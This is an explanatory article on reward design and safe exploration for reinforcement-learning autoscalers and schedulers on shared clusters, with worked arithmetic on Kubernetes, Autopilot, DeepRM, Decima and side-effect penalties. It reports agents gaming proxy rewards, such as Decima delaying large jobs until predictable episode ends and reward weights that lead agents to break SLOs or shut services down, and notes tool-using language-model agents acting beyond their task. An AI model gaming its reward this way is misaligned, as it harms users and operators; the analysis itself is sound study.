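# Safe exploration and reward design for reinforcement-learning agents on shared computing infrastructure

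## How reinforcement learning runs a shared computing system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a system, picks an action and receives a numerical score for the result. Over many rounds it shifts towards the actions that bring higher total scores. Researchers have trained robots, game players and language models this way. For more than a decade they have also tried using it to run computer clusters, where the agent decides how many copies of a program to keep alive, which machine gets which job and how to split traffic.

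Most clusters serve many tenants at once, where a tenant is any user or application that shares the machines. This makes two parts of reinforcement learning harder than they are in a game. The first is reward design, which means writing the operators' goals as a formula called the reward function. The agent maximises this function even if it does not capture those goals. The second is safe exploration, which means learning while keeping harmful trials within a stated limit. On a live cluster, a harmful trial affects real users, some of whom have nothing to do with the agent.

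### One autoscaler, step by step

A controller is a program that makes one kind of resource decision, using a learned policy or a fixed rule. An autoscaler is a controller that sets the number of replicas, the running copies of an application. The autoscaler described next is hypothetical, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

A service receives 800 requests a second. Each replica can handle 100 a second, and the operators allow at most 20 replicas. Their service-level objective (SLO), a stated target for service quality, is that no more than 0.1% of requests may exceed the latency limit. Real SLOs have the same form. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen et al., 2020), which describes Google's internal autoscaler, gives the example of a service that must answer 95% of requests within 50 milliseconds.

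With ten replicas, the invented service runs at 80% of its capacity and no request is late. With nine, utilisation rises to 89% and 0.4% of requests are late, four times the allowance. Eight replicas would run at 100%, leaving no spare capacity to clear a queue once one forms. Ten is therefore the right number at this load, but the agent starts without this information.

At regular intervals, for example every minute, the agent reads the state, which consists of the request rate, the replica count and recent utilisation. It then takes one of three actions: removing a replica, adding one or changing nothing. The cluster carries out the action, and a minute later the agent receives a new state and a reward. The reward might fall a little for each billed replica and a lot for late requests. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$.

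Researchers write the whole arrangement as a Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r$ is the reward. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent's aim is to maximise not the next reward but the expected discounted return,

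$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The choice has practical consequences. Suppose a new replica takes five minutes to start. Its cost falls on the very next reward, while its benefit arrives five steps later. With $\gamma = 0.5$ that benefit counts for about 3% of its face value, and the agent will hardly ever add capacity ahead of a rush. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it counts for 95%.

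To get from rewards to a policy, many methods keep an estimate $V(s)$ of the return to expect from each state. In the simplest versions, as Weng (2019), in *Cloud Management with Reinforcement Learning*, sets them out, the estimates sit in a table, and after every step the agent corrects one entry:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the entry moves. A table with one entry per state and action is updated the same way, and the agent can use it to choose the action with the highest value in its current state. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network.

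### Why the agent has to try things

The agent updates its entry for "ten replicas, remove one" only when it removes a replica while running ten. If it has run ten replicas since launch, it has no direct evidence about how nine would perform. With slightly different code, nine might serve everyone on time for a tenth less money, but the agent could not determine this from its records of running ten. Exploration means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn.

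A common method, which Weng also describes, is $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. With probability $\epsilon$ the agent picks uniformly at random among all its actions, and otherwise it takes the best one it has found. If the invented service uses an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 and the agent makes one decision a minute, one in sixty of its 1,440 daily decisions is a random removal, or 24 a day. When a removal takes the service from ten replicas to nine, 192 of the next minute's 48,000 requests are late, where the SLO's rate would allow 48. If each removal lasted only a minute, the late requests they caused would total less than 0.01% of the day's 69 million requests.

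If the agent could instead set the replica count directly, anywhere from 1 to 20, the same $\epsilon$ would give 72 random draws a day. Seven of the twenty possible settings (one to seven replicas) cannot carry 800 requests a second, so the agent would overload the service about 25 times a day. Even with the same learning algorithm, how much harm exploration does depends heavily on which actions the engineers allow.

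### What a real cluster does to the loop

A reinforcement-learning agent on a shared cluster gets its reward after a delay, cannot start over, and shares the system with other users, unlike an agent in a single-player game.

Measurements arrive late and lack detail. Google's monitoring system samples each task about once a second, but Rzadca and colleagues report that Autopilot works from histograms that typically cover five minutes. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes a research autoscaler that samples every 60 seconds. Stale readings can lead an agent to credit the wrong action. If the agent removes a replica and then receives a utilisation figure from before the removal, the removal appears harmless, and the agent has reason to repeat it.

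New capacity takes time to become useful. A program that is still warming up may use a lot of processor time without serving anyone, so a controller that treats high processor use as a sign of demand will start even more copies. Slow starts also make exploration delay more requests. If the invented service needs five minutes to start a replacement, each trial at nine replicas lasts six minutes instead of one, and the day's share of late requests rises from under 0.01% to about 0.04%, before counting any trials that overlap.

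Raising one job's memory limit can disrupt other jobs on the same machine. According to Rzadca and colleagues, a median Google cluster has roughly 10,000 machines, and a single machine runs dozens of tasks. When a job's memory limit goes up and its tasks no longer fit, Borg (Google's cluster manager) terminates lower-priority tasks to make room. Those tasks restart on other machines, where they may displace tasks of still lower priority. Google drastically cut the effective number of priority levels to curb such cascades. An agent that requests more memory for one job receives no penalty for these disruptions unless the reward includes one.

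Other workloads on the same machines also disturb what the agent learns. Ten replicas on lightly loaded machines may look to the agent like the same state as ten replicas beside a heavy batch job but behave differently, which breaks the Markov assumption. Demand is also getting less regular. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model serving as bursty, with requests of widely varying length and many tenants on the same hardware.

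*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) argues that standard algorithms assume a process that is stationary or drifts slowly, a single number as the reward, and a manageable set of actions, and that orchestration (the runtime decisions that keep a distributed system going) violates all three assumptions. The paper also points out that a cluster is easier than it looks in one respect, because the immediate rules of each action are known before any data exists, even though nobody can fully predict how the action will affect queues and neighbours. For example, a controller cannot remove a replica when none exist, and routing shares have to add up to one. Standard formulations ignore these rules and leave the agent to discover by trial what the interface documentation already states.

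How hard an action is to take back varies a good deal from task to task. Khilji and colleagues rate five classes of task:

| Task | Form of the action | Delay before the effect shows | Reversibility | Risk | Status in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | one step down, none, or one up | seconds to minutes | partial | medium | heuristics with machine-learned parts (Autopilot) |
| Load balancing and routing | shares of traffic that sum to one | seconds | high | low | heuristics |
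| Resource allocation | amounts within capacity | seconds to minutes | partial | high | reinforcement learning in simulation only |
| Placement and migration | yes or no for each job and machine | minutes to hours | low | high | heuristics |
| SLO-driven control | a mix of switches and dials | variable | very low | very high | largely underexplored |

The invented autoscaler belongs in the top row. Its actions are only partly reversible, because the agent can restore the tenth replica after a start-up delay but cannot undo the delay to requests in the meantime. These ratings are judgements about whole classes and hide variation within each one. For example, removing a copy of a stateless web server matters much less than removing a database node. Khilji and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has its most credible results in load balancing and simple scaling, which conventional rules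 already handle well. A learning agent therefore has little to improve on the tasks where its mistakes do little harm.

### What runs in production now

The simplest autoscaler is a threshold rule, which adds a replica when utilisation rises above one level and removes a replica when it drops below another. Operators can easily understand the rule, but it handles delay poorly. Khilji and colleagues found in simulation that a bare threshold rule acting on stale readings can swing back and forth between its minimum and maximum replica counts.

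Kubernetes, the most widely deployed orchestrator, ships with something better. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* documents a loop that runs every 15 seconds by default and applies a proportional rule:

$$\text{desired replicas} = \left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{measured value}}{\text{target value}} \right\rceil$$

Suppose the invented service has a utilisation target of 80%. At 800 requests a second, ten replicas run at 80% utilisation, so the ratio of actual to target utilisation is 1 and the number of replicas stays the same. If the load jumps to 1,000 requests a second, utilisation reaches 100% and the number of replicas rises to 13 (10 × 100/80 = 12.5, rounded up). The same calculation in Kubernetes (2025) takes a larger service from 50 replicas to 60 when utilisation is 90% against a 75% target.

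The tolerance band and the stabilisation window keep the replica count from jittering. The tolerance band blocks any change while the ratio is within 10% of 1, so a rise to 840 requests a second (84% utilisation, a ratio of 1.05) has no effect. The stabilisation window delays decreases but not increases. Before removing replicas, the controller takes the highest of its recommendations from the past five minutes. If the load falls to 600 requests a second, the formula immediately gives eight replicas, but the service keeps ten until the higher recommendations are more than five minutes old.

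The controller also leans towards too many replicas when it handles bad data. When some pods (the Kubernetes units that correspond to replicas here) report no metrics, the controller treats them as exactly at the target when scaling down and at zero when scaling up, which makes either change smaller. If operators have configured several metrics, the controller uses the largest resulting replica count. If one metric is unreadable and the others favour a reduction, it skips the reduction. Engineers wrote these precautions by hand, and a learning agent that replaces the rule starts without them.

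The utilisation rule has no term for latency. If the load on the invented service falls to 700, the controller settles on nine replicas. If the load then climbs to 790, the ratio is 1.097, just inside the tolerance band, so the controller stays at nine. That load is just below the point at which nine replicas make 0.4% of requests late. The controller adds a tenth replica only at about 792. Unless operators supply a latency metric, the controller does not check the SLO, and meeting it depends on somebody having picked a good utilisation target.

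Google's Autopilot goes further and uses machine learning. It scales horizontally by changing the number of tasks in a job, and vertically by changing each task's processor and memory limits. To set the number of tasks, by default it takes the maximum or 95th percentile of processor use over the past 72 hours and divides it by the target utilisation. On the invented service, with the maximum and an 80% target, a peak of 1,200 requests a second yesterday keeps 15 replicas running today. Most job owners choose to wait even longer before scaling down. Rzadca and colleagues report that roughly 40% of jobs defer reductions for two days and another 35% for three.

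The vertical part has a simple version and a learned one. In the simple version Autopilot computes a statistic over past use, with older samples fading (their weight halves every 12 hours for processor use and every 48 for memory), and then adds a safety margin of 10–15%. The learned version begins with a cost. For every candidate limit $L$ it counts the recent samples above the limit, $o(L)$, and below it, $u(L)$, and chooses the limit that minimises

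$$w_o\, o(L) + w_u\, u(L) + w_\Delta\, \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is 1 if the limit would change and 0 if it would not. Overruns stand for delayed users, underruns for idle hardware, and the last term for the disruption that a change can cause. Many such models run side by side with different decay rates and safety margins, and for each job Autopilot picks the one whose past choices would have cost least.

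This closely resembles reinforcement learning, and the paper acknowledges the debt, but Autopilot hardly needs to explore, which matters a great deal for safety. Rzadca and colleagues compare their problem with a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Autopilot is nearly free of that restriction. Once the log shows how much memory a task used, anyone can compute how any other limit would have performed, except in the rare case where the limit was so low that the task was killed. The invented autoscaler does need to explore, because a log from ten replicas doesn't show what the latency would have been with nine.

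Borg publishes a maximum rate at which it expects to evict tasks, and applications have to be built to survive it. The actual rate is lower, and Google treats the difference as room for Autopilot to experiment with task limits, even if a task occasionally runs out of memory and fails.

In 2020, Autopilot managed jobs that accounted for over 48% of Google's fleet-wide resource use. Jobs under the learned recommender reportedly left 23% of their memory limit unused on average, against 46% for manually managed jobs with soft limits and 60% for those with hard limits. Google did not assign jobs to Autopilot at random, so this comparison could overstate its benefit. Better evidence comes from 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Their average unused share fell from 75% the month before to 20% the month after.

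Agents that learn by exploring have had no comparable success in this area. As of June 2026, Khilji and colleagues state that reinforcement learning for service orchestration "is not used in production at scale", though their re-test of three well-known systems gave them reason to doubt the usual technical explanations for this. Other work from 2026 is consistent with their statement. *Learning to Remember* reports experiments on two lab clusters, with five nodes and two nodes. *Learning to Score* (2026) raises concerns about the safety of replacing the existing job scheduler with a fully learned one. It keeps the existing scheduler and uses reinforcement learning only to tune the weights in that scheduler's scoring functions.

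### Narrow controllers and language-model agents

The controllers described so far are narrow. Each reads a few numbers and chooses from a short list of actions, which limits the harm it can do. In the hypothetical service, the agent can remove at most one replica per minute and can never run more than twenty in total. An engineer can list the possible actions and put a check on each.

A language-model agent with access to tools receives a task in words, such as finding out why a deployment fails, and acts by writing shell commands, calls to a cloud provider's interface and changes to configuration files, which other software executes. Developers also train such agents by reinforcement learning, often with a single reward at the end of a long task. The loop of state, action and reward is formally the same, but the agent can run any command its credentials permit. The nearest equivalent to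 the cap of twenty on a replica count is the set of permissions that operators thought to withhold. Because nobody can list in advance what every permitted command would do, incidents with these agents can reach well beyond the task at hand.

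## Turning operators' goals into a reward function

The operators of the hypothetical service want few late requests, a small bill and a replica count that stays the same when nothing else has changed. An engineer has to combine these goals in a single reward function. This is easiest when the operators care about only one metric, because the engineer can sometimes write a per-step reward whose total equals that metric exactly. Two job schedulers, DeepRM (2016) and Decima (2018), use rewards of this kind, and much of the later work on learned cluster management builds on them.

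### Rewards that add up to the metric

In *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) introduced DeepRM, a neural network that decides which waiting jobs to start on a simulated cluster. They wanted to keep the average slowdown low. A job's slowdown is $S_j = C_j / T_j$, where $C_j$ is the time from its arrival to its completion and $T_j$ is the time it would need if it started at once. A job that waits for two time steps and then runs for two has a slowdown of 2.

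At each time step DeepRM receives the reward

$$r_t = -\sum_{j \in J_t} \frac{1}{T_j}$$

where $J_t$ is the set of jobs then waiting or running. Job $j$ belongs to that set for exactly $C_j$ steps. Over a whole episode (one training run from start to finish) it therefore contributes $-1/T_j$ a total of $C_j$ times, and

$$\sum_t r_t = -\sum_j C_j \cdot \frac{1}{T_j} = -\sum_j S_j .$$

Each episode has a fixed number of jobs, so the policy that maximizes total reward also minimizes average slowdown.

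The match depends on the discount, the length of the episode and which jobs the reward counts. Mao and colleagues set the discount $\gamma$ to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delay 100 steps into the episode would count for only 37% of its real size. The episode runs until every job has finished, so the total includes each job's full slowdown. The sum covers every job in the system, although the network receives the details of only the first ten waiting jobs. If the reward covered only those ten, the agent could keep later arrivals out of the total by leaving the ten places full.

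Decima, which *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) describes, schedules jobs for Spark, a system that splits data processing into stages and runs them in parallel. Its usual target is the average job completion time. Decima makes a decision whenever new stages become ready to run, which happens at irregular moments, so its penalty is weighted by the time elapsed:

$$r_k = -(t_k - t_{k-1})\, J_k$$

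Here $t_k$ is the time of the $k$-th action and $J_k$ is the number of jobs in the system between the previous action and this one. The rewards sum to minus the area under the graph of job count over time. Dividing that area by the length of the episode gives the average number of jobs in the system, $L$.

The last step uses Little's law from queueing theory. In a system at steady state, $L = \lambda W$, where $L$ is the average number of jobs in the system, $\lambda$ is the rate at which jobs arrive, and $W$ is the average time a job spends in the system. The scheduler can't change $\lambda$, so any policy that lowers $L$ lowers $W$ in the same proportion. If a job arrives every 10 seconds and the cluster holds six jobs on average, the mean completion time is 60 seconds. Reducing the average to five jobs lowers the mean completion time to 50 seconds.

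Weighting by time is essential here because Decima can assign free capacity in one action or several. Under a flat penalty of $-J_k$ per action, it could raise its score by combining its decisions into fewer actions, without finishing any job sooner.

Even with an exact reward, an agent can learn bad behavior from the way training episodes end. Early in training, Decima schedules so badly that queues pile up, so its developers cut the first episodes short and lengthened them as the policy improved. If the cut-off came at a predictable time, the agent learned to put off large jobs until the episode was over, because jobs left unfinished at that point incurred no further penalty. In continuous operation, the same policy starved some jobs indefinitely. The developers therefore drew each episode's length at random from an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, the expected time remaining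 is the same however long the episode has run, so the agent cannot predict when the episode will end and delay jobs until then.

The same scheduler, Decima, had a second difficulty. A burst of large jobs may arrive after an action, or almost nothing, so the penalty can vary enormously for reasons unrelated to the action. Decima's training replayed the same sequence of arrivals in several episodes and scored each action against the average for that sequence, which removes this variation. This works in a simulator, but operators can't replay a live cluster's traffic to see what penalty a different action would have produced.

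Choosing the metric is a separate decision, and it has large effects. Mao and colleagues trained a second version of DeepRM to minimise completion time, with a reward of minus one per unfinished job at each step. They compared both versions with hand-written heuristics on simulated jobs whose total demand was 130% of the cluster's capacity:

| Scheduler | Average slowdown | Average completion time (steps) |
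|---|---|---|
| DeepRM trained on slowdown | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| DeepRM trained on completion time | 4.16 | 15.08 |
| Tetris*, which balances short jobs against tight packing | 4.59 | 16.25 |
| Shortest job first | 4.89 | 16.59 |

Each version of DeepRM has the best result on the metric it was trained on, but the version trained on slowdown has a worse completion time than both heuristics in the table.

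Mao and colleagues also examined the source of the gains. At 110% load, in 23.4% of time steps, DeepRM held back a job that would have fitted. The job held back was almost always a large one, which kept room for small jobs yet to arrive. Small jobs outnumbered large ones by four to one in this workload, so the average slowdown fell while the large jobs waited longer. On a shared cluster, the longer waits would fall on the tenants who submit large jobs, and an average over all jobs does not show this.

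### Putting several goals on one scale

Most operators care about more than one metric. The usual terms in a reward are service quality, resource cost, utilisation, churn and sometimes the effect on other tenants. Engineers generally rescale each term to run from 0 to 1, since a request and a euro have no common unit. For the invented service at a steady 800 requests a second, common versions of these terms take the following values:

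| Term | How it is measured | Ten replicas | Nine replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service quality, by share | late requests as a share of all requests | 0 | 0.004 |
| Service quality, by breach | 1 if the SLO is broken, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Resource cost | replicas as a share of the cap of 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Utilisation | load as a share of capacity | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Churn | 1 if the replica count has just changed, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

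All of these lie between 0 and 1, but going from ten replicas to nine changes them by very different amounts. The share of late requests changes by 0.004 and the breach measure by 1, although both describe the same event.

A third way to measure service quality is a ratio. Qiu, Mao and colleagues, in *AWARE*, a framework for running learned autoscalers on Kubernetes, divide the latency that the SLO allows by the latency they measure, and cap the result at 1. Their reward, which they took from an earlier autoscaler called FIRM, is

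$$r_t = \alpha \cdot SP_t \cdot |R| + (1-\alpha) \sum_{i \in R} RU_i$$

where $SP_t$ is the capped ratio, $R$ is the set of managed resources, $RU_i$ is the utilisation of resource $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Multiplying by $|R|$, the number of resources, gives the two parts the same range.

Suppose an engineer applies this to the invented service with processor time as the only resource and $\alpha = 0.5$. Ten replicas earn $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.90$. Nine earn more if the ratio stays above 0.911, so dropping to nine raises the score even when measured latency breaches the SLO, provided it is less than about 10% over the limit.

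Rewarding utilisation also penalises the same machines a second time, because under a steady load utilisation depends only on the number of replicas. Going from 20 replicas to 19 raises the invented service's utilisation by 2.1 percentage points, while going from ten to nine raises it by 8.9 points. The term's incentive to remove a replica is therefore about four times as strong at ten replicas, where removing one does damage, as it is at 20.

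### Weights as exchange rates

The most common way to combine the terms is a weighted sum. For the invented autoscaler, let the penalty at each step be

$$p = 0.90\,v + 0.09\,\frac{n}{20} + 0.01\,c$$

where $v$ is the share of late requests, $n$ is the number of replicas and $c$ is 1 if the agent has just changed that number. The reward is $-p$. Service quality has ten times the weight of cost, which looks cautious.

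When the replica count is steady, the churn term is zero. The penalty per step is then $0.09 \times 0.50 = 0.0450$ for ten replicas and $0.90 \times 0.004 + 0.09 \times 0.45 = 0.0036 + 0.0405 = 0.0441$ for nine, so a well-trained agent runs nine replicas and breaks the SLO all day. Dropping from ten to nine adds a one-time penalty of 0.01, which the lower per-step penalty offsets in a little over 11 minutes. The agent stops at nine because eight replicas would make far more requests late.

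The flaw is that the reward function penalizes one replica as much as it penalizes 0.5% of requests being late, which is five times what the SLO allows. Each replica lowers the reward by $0.09 / 20 = 0.0045$ per step, and a share $x$ of late requests lowers it by $0.90x$, so the two penalties are equal at $x = 0.005$. The agent will therefore remove any replica that keeps fewer than 0.5% of requests from being late, including the tenth, which prevents only 0.4%.

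At this rate, about 276,000 requests a day are late, while the SLO allows 69,000. The random removals described in the previous section, at their shortest, caused about 4,600 late requests. In this example, a slightly wrong weight causes about 60 times as many late requests as exploration, and it keeps causing them after the agent stops learning.

Raising the weight on violations helps up to a point. If it were 50 times the weight on cost, saving one replica would offset an extra 0.1% of requests being late, and the agent would keep ten replicas at this load. At another load, ten replicas might leave 0.05% of requests late and nine 0.14%. The difference is only 0.09%, so the agent would still drop to nine and break the SLO. This happens because a weighted sum penalises every late request equally, while the SLO sets a limit of 0.1%. Only a very large weight would keep the agent within that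 limit at all loads, and the agent would then run replicas that the service seldom needs. Khilji and colleagues call it a category error to trade an SLO off against other terms at all, and they favour hard limits.

The breach measure uses the same threshold as the SLO. With the same weights, the penalty for nine replicas is now $0.90 + 0.0405 = 0.9405$, against 0.0450 for ten, so the agent keeps the tenth replica. But this measure rewards the wrong behavior when the service is overloaded. Suppose the load rises to 2,500 requests a second and stays there. Twenty replicas can serve only 2,000, so the SLO is broken whatever the agent does. The penalty per step is then $0.90 + 0.09 = 0.99$ with twenty replicas and 0.9045 with one, so the agent scores best by shutting down nearly the whole service when the load is highest.

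Rossi, in *A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment*, used a breach measure of this kind and varied the weights. The simulated application could have up to ten replicas and had a target response time of 15 milliseconds. The agent learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run cost of each action:

| Weight on performance | Weight on resources | Time over the target | Average replicas |
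|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.05% | 6.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 39.23% | 3.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 88.51% | 1.58 |

With equal weights, the application missed its target nearly two-fifths of the time. The relative penalties for using replicas and missing the target partly explain this. If the resource term is the replica count divided by the cap of ten, then under equal weights adding one replica lowers the reward as much as being over the target for another 10% of the time.

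However, the weights alone do not determine the outcome. With the same equal weights, a simpler table-based agent was over the target 13.26% of the time and used 5.13 replicas, more than the 4.17 it used with all the weight on performance. Rossi attributes this to the agent still exploring. An operator who tunes the weights by watching an agent that is still learning can easily misjudge their effect.

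### A published autoscaler that priced churn at 0.01

The weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 come from a container autoscaler that Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini (2019) proposed in *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* and tested in simulation and on a prototype. In June 2026 Khilji and colleagues re-ran it in simulation and reported that its cost function applies these weights to compliance with the service agreement, resources and reconfigurations, respectively.

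Under normal conditions, the learned policy made roughly 1,500 reconfigurations in each window of the workload, while a simple threshold rule included with the same simulator made 56. This 27-fold difference barely changes the total cost. If each reconfiguration counts as one unit before weighting, the extra 1,444 add about 14 cost units.

The threshold rule was already ahead, and Khilji and colleagues give two figures for its lead. In their pre-registered test, which compared the two controllers on 30 matched windows, it led by 85.8 cost units. In their analysis of the churn weight, it led by 99 at first and by 487 when they raised the weight to 0.30. The right baseline for the effect of raising the weight is 99, because it comes from the same calculation as the 487. The paper does not explain why 99 and 85.8 differ. The gap of 13 units is close to the penalty for the extra reconfigurations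 at 0.01 each, so the smaller figure may leave churn out, but that is a guess from the arithmetic.

Khilji and colleagues compared the learned policy with its rivals under a range of churn weights. The weight changed the size of the lead but never which controller won. The low weight therefore did not reverse any result, but it did hide how the learned policy behaved, because the total cost alone does not show that it reconfigured the application 27 times as often as a simple rule. The researchers recommend reporting violations, churn, overload peaks and tail latency (the delay of the slowest requests) separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

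A high churn weight has drawbacks too. Suppose a surge makes 5% of the invented service's requests late, and one more replica, available at once, would prevent this. The late requests reduce the reward by $0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.045$ per step, and the replica would reduce it by 0.0045. With a churn weight of 0.01, the agent gains by adding the replica immediately. With a churn weight of 0.30 and the other weights unchanged, adding it raises the total reward only if the surge lasts more than seven minutes. If surges are usually shorter than that, the agent learns not to add replicas for them.

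### Weights that change during operation

If fixed weights are wrong in some conditions, one option is to let them change. *SLA-MORL* (Mostafa, Mohan and Wang, 2025) does this for machine-learning training jobs on a shared cluster. (An SLA, or service-level agreement, is a contract that sets targets such as a deadline or a budget.) Its agent can add or remove a graphics processor, a set of ordinary processor cores, or both while a job is running.

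The user first picks a priority, which sets base weights for time, cost and utilisation. These are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for a user in a hurry, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for one on a budget, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for a balance. When the job misses a target, the system raises the weight on that objective and then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{w_i^{\text{base}} + \alpha v_i}{\sum_j \left(w_j^{\text{base}} + \alpha v_j\right)}$$

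Here $v_i$ is the severity of the violation, from 0 (none) to 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The reward is the weighted sum of scores for time, cost and utilisation, minus a penalty for violating the agreement. The utilisation score is higher near a target of 80% for graphics processors and 70% for ordinary processors, so the agent isn't rewarded for running everything at the limit.

For a user on a budget whose job has reached the top of the severity scale for delay, the weight on time rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the weight on cost falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Even then, time is weighted only as heavily as cost, so any further pressure to meet the deadline has to come from the separate penalty.

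An engineer who applied the scheme to the invented autoscaler would need that penalty. Suppose the weights start at 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and running nine replicas counts as a violation of severity 1. The weight on late requests rises to 1.40, and rescaling turns the weights on lateness and cost into 0.933 and 0.06. Running nine replicas then lowers the reward by $0.933 \times 0.004 + 0.06 \times 0.45 = 0.0307$ per step. Running ten replicas violates nothing, so the base weights apply and the reward falls by 0.0450. Because rescaling reduces the weight on cost during a violation, the agent scores better by staying in violation than by ending it. A separate penalty of more than 0.0143 per step would reverse this. Weights of this kind also change only after a target has been missed, when users have already been affected.

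Mostafa and colleagues tested their system on 13 training workloads. Compared with a fixed allocation of one graphics processor, they report average improvements of 63.7% for users who put time first and 49.8% for those who put cost first. A single recommendation made before the job starts achieved 33.4% and 38.7%. The changing weights may contribute little to the full system's gains, because the system also learns from logs of earlier jobs and from short trial runs, and none of the five alternatives in the main comparison differs from it only in keeping the weights fixed.

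### Charging the agent for harm to neighbours

Every reward so far scores only the application or the jobs that the agent manages. Penney, Li and colleagues, in *RAPID*, designed a reward that also counts the other workloads on the same server. One workload has high priority and a latency target. The others are best-effort jobs with no target, which should get whatever the important workload can spare. The agent decides how to divide memory bandwidth and how fast each group's processor cores run. Let $\rho$ be the high-priority workload's latency divided by its target. The reward is

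$$r = \begin{cases} -\min(\rho,\ 2.5) & \text{if } \rho > 1 \\ 0.33\,F + 0.67\,M - \max(\rho - 0.5,\ 0) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $F$ and $M$ score the core speed and the memory bandwidth that the best-effort jobs receive.

When the target is met, the agent is rewarded for what it gives to the best-effort jobs, minus a deduction that grows as latency rises from half the target to the full target. The deduction encourages the agent to keep a safety margin, which it needs because a server takes time to respond to a new allocation. When the target is missed, the agent receives only the penalty. If $F$ and $M$ run from 0 to 1, a step with full allocations and latency at 90% of the target earns 0.6, and a step at 110% earns −1.1 however well the best-effort jobs are doing.

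This is stricter than a weighted sum, but the agent still maximises a total over many steps, so two steps at 0.6 outweigh one at −1.1. The cap of 2.5 also means that a latency of ten times the target is penalised no more than one of 2.5 times the target. Penney and colleagues chose the cap because any violation that bad calls for the same response, throttling the best-effort jobs as far as possible, and because extreme values make the agent's estimates noisy.

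The harm was difficult to measure because latency readings taken every second in RAPID's experiments could differ from the long-term average by more than 100%, even under constant load. Averaging over about 15 seconds gives a steadier figure but slows learning. RAPID therefore trains a small model to predict latency from hardware counters, such as how often a processor stalls while waiting for memory. After a short sampling phase, it computes the reward from these predictions every 0.2 seconds. Any systematic error in the predictions becomes an error in the reward.

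Penney and colleagues report large improvements over earlier methods, but they gave the rival reinforcement-learning agent the same reward, so their results don't test it. The reward also protects jobs unevenly. If a best-effort job gets almost no resources for an hour, the agent loses some reward but incurs no penalty, and the formula does not distinguish between best-effort tenants.

### General penalties for side effects

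RAPID's reward covers only harm to workloads with a known target. AI safety researchers have tried to cover harms that nobody has listed by penalising an agent based on how much its actions change what remains possible afterwards.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises the agent for every state that is harder to reach from the present state than from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Breaking a vase makes all states with an intact vase unreachable, so it incurs a large penalty, whereas moving the vase incurs a small one. On a cluster, deleting a tenant's only copy of a dataset would likewise incur a large penalty, and pausing that tenant's job a small one.

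Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. The agent is not meant to pursue these goals. They serve as measuring instruments, and the modified reward is

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{Z(s)} \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return on auxiliary goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues only that goal. The action $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. The term $Z(s)$ is the sum of $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ over all $i$ and keeps the penalty on a steady scale, while $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

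Suppose the invented autoscaler has one auxiliary goal, the number of tasks that a neighbour's batch job finishes in the next hour. If the agent does nothing now, 100 tasks are attainable. If it adds a replica that pushes some running tasks off their machine, only 90 are attainable, because the lost work has to be redone. The penalty is $\lambda \times 10/100$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 0.01, about twice the 0.0045 that the replica costs per step.

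Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it also applies when the agent helps another job. If removing a replica frees memory and raises the batch job's attainable total to 110 tasks, the agent receives the same 0.01 penalty. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from collecting power that it might use later, but this also penalises an autoscaler for giving capacity back. Relative reachability in its usual form counts only losses, so it avoids this problem.

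Both methods also depend heavily on the baseline. Inaction is a sensible baseline for a robot in a room full of vases, but when an autoscaler faces a surge in demand, inaction harms users and the penalty falls on the action that would help them. The timing of the comparison also matters. If the baseline assumes the agent was inactive from the start, the agent can lower its penalty by later undoing its own useful work, which researchers call offsetting. Comparing each action only with inaction at that same moment removes this incentive, but it also makes harm from earlier steps part of the new baseline, so the agent has no reason to repair it.

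With these penalties, an engineer still has to choose the weight $\lambda$ and the auxiliary goals, and a harm that affects none of those goals goes unpenalized. Researchers have tested the two methods mainly in small grid worlds and simple games, and none of the cluster rewards described above includes either. Applying them to a cluster would also be difficult in practice because the agent has to learn the values $Q_i$ from experience, so it needs data from evictions to estimate how much an eviction harms a neighbour.

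## How proxy rewards depart from what operators want

Every reward function in the previous section is a proxy reward, a formula that stands in for goals the operators cannot write down in full. The true reward is a hypothetical score that would match those goals exactly. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward, intentionally or not, in ways that don't advance the operators' goals or that work against them.

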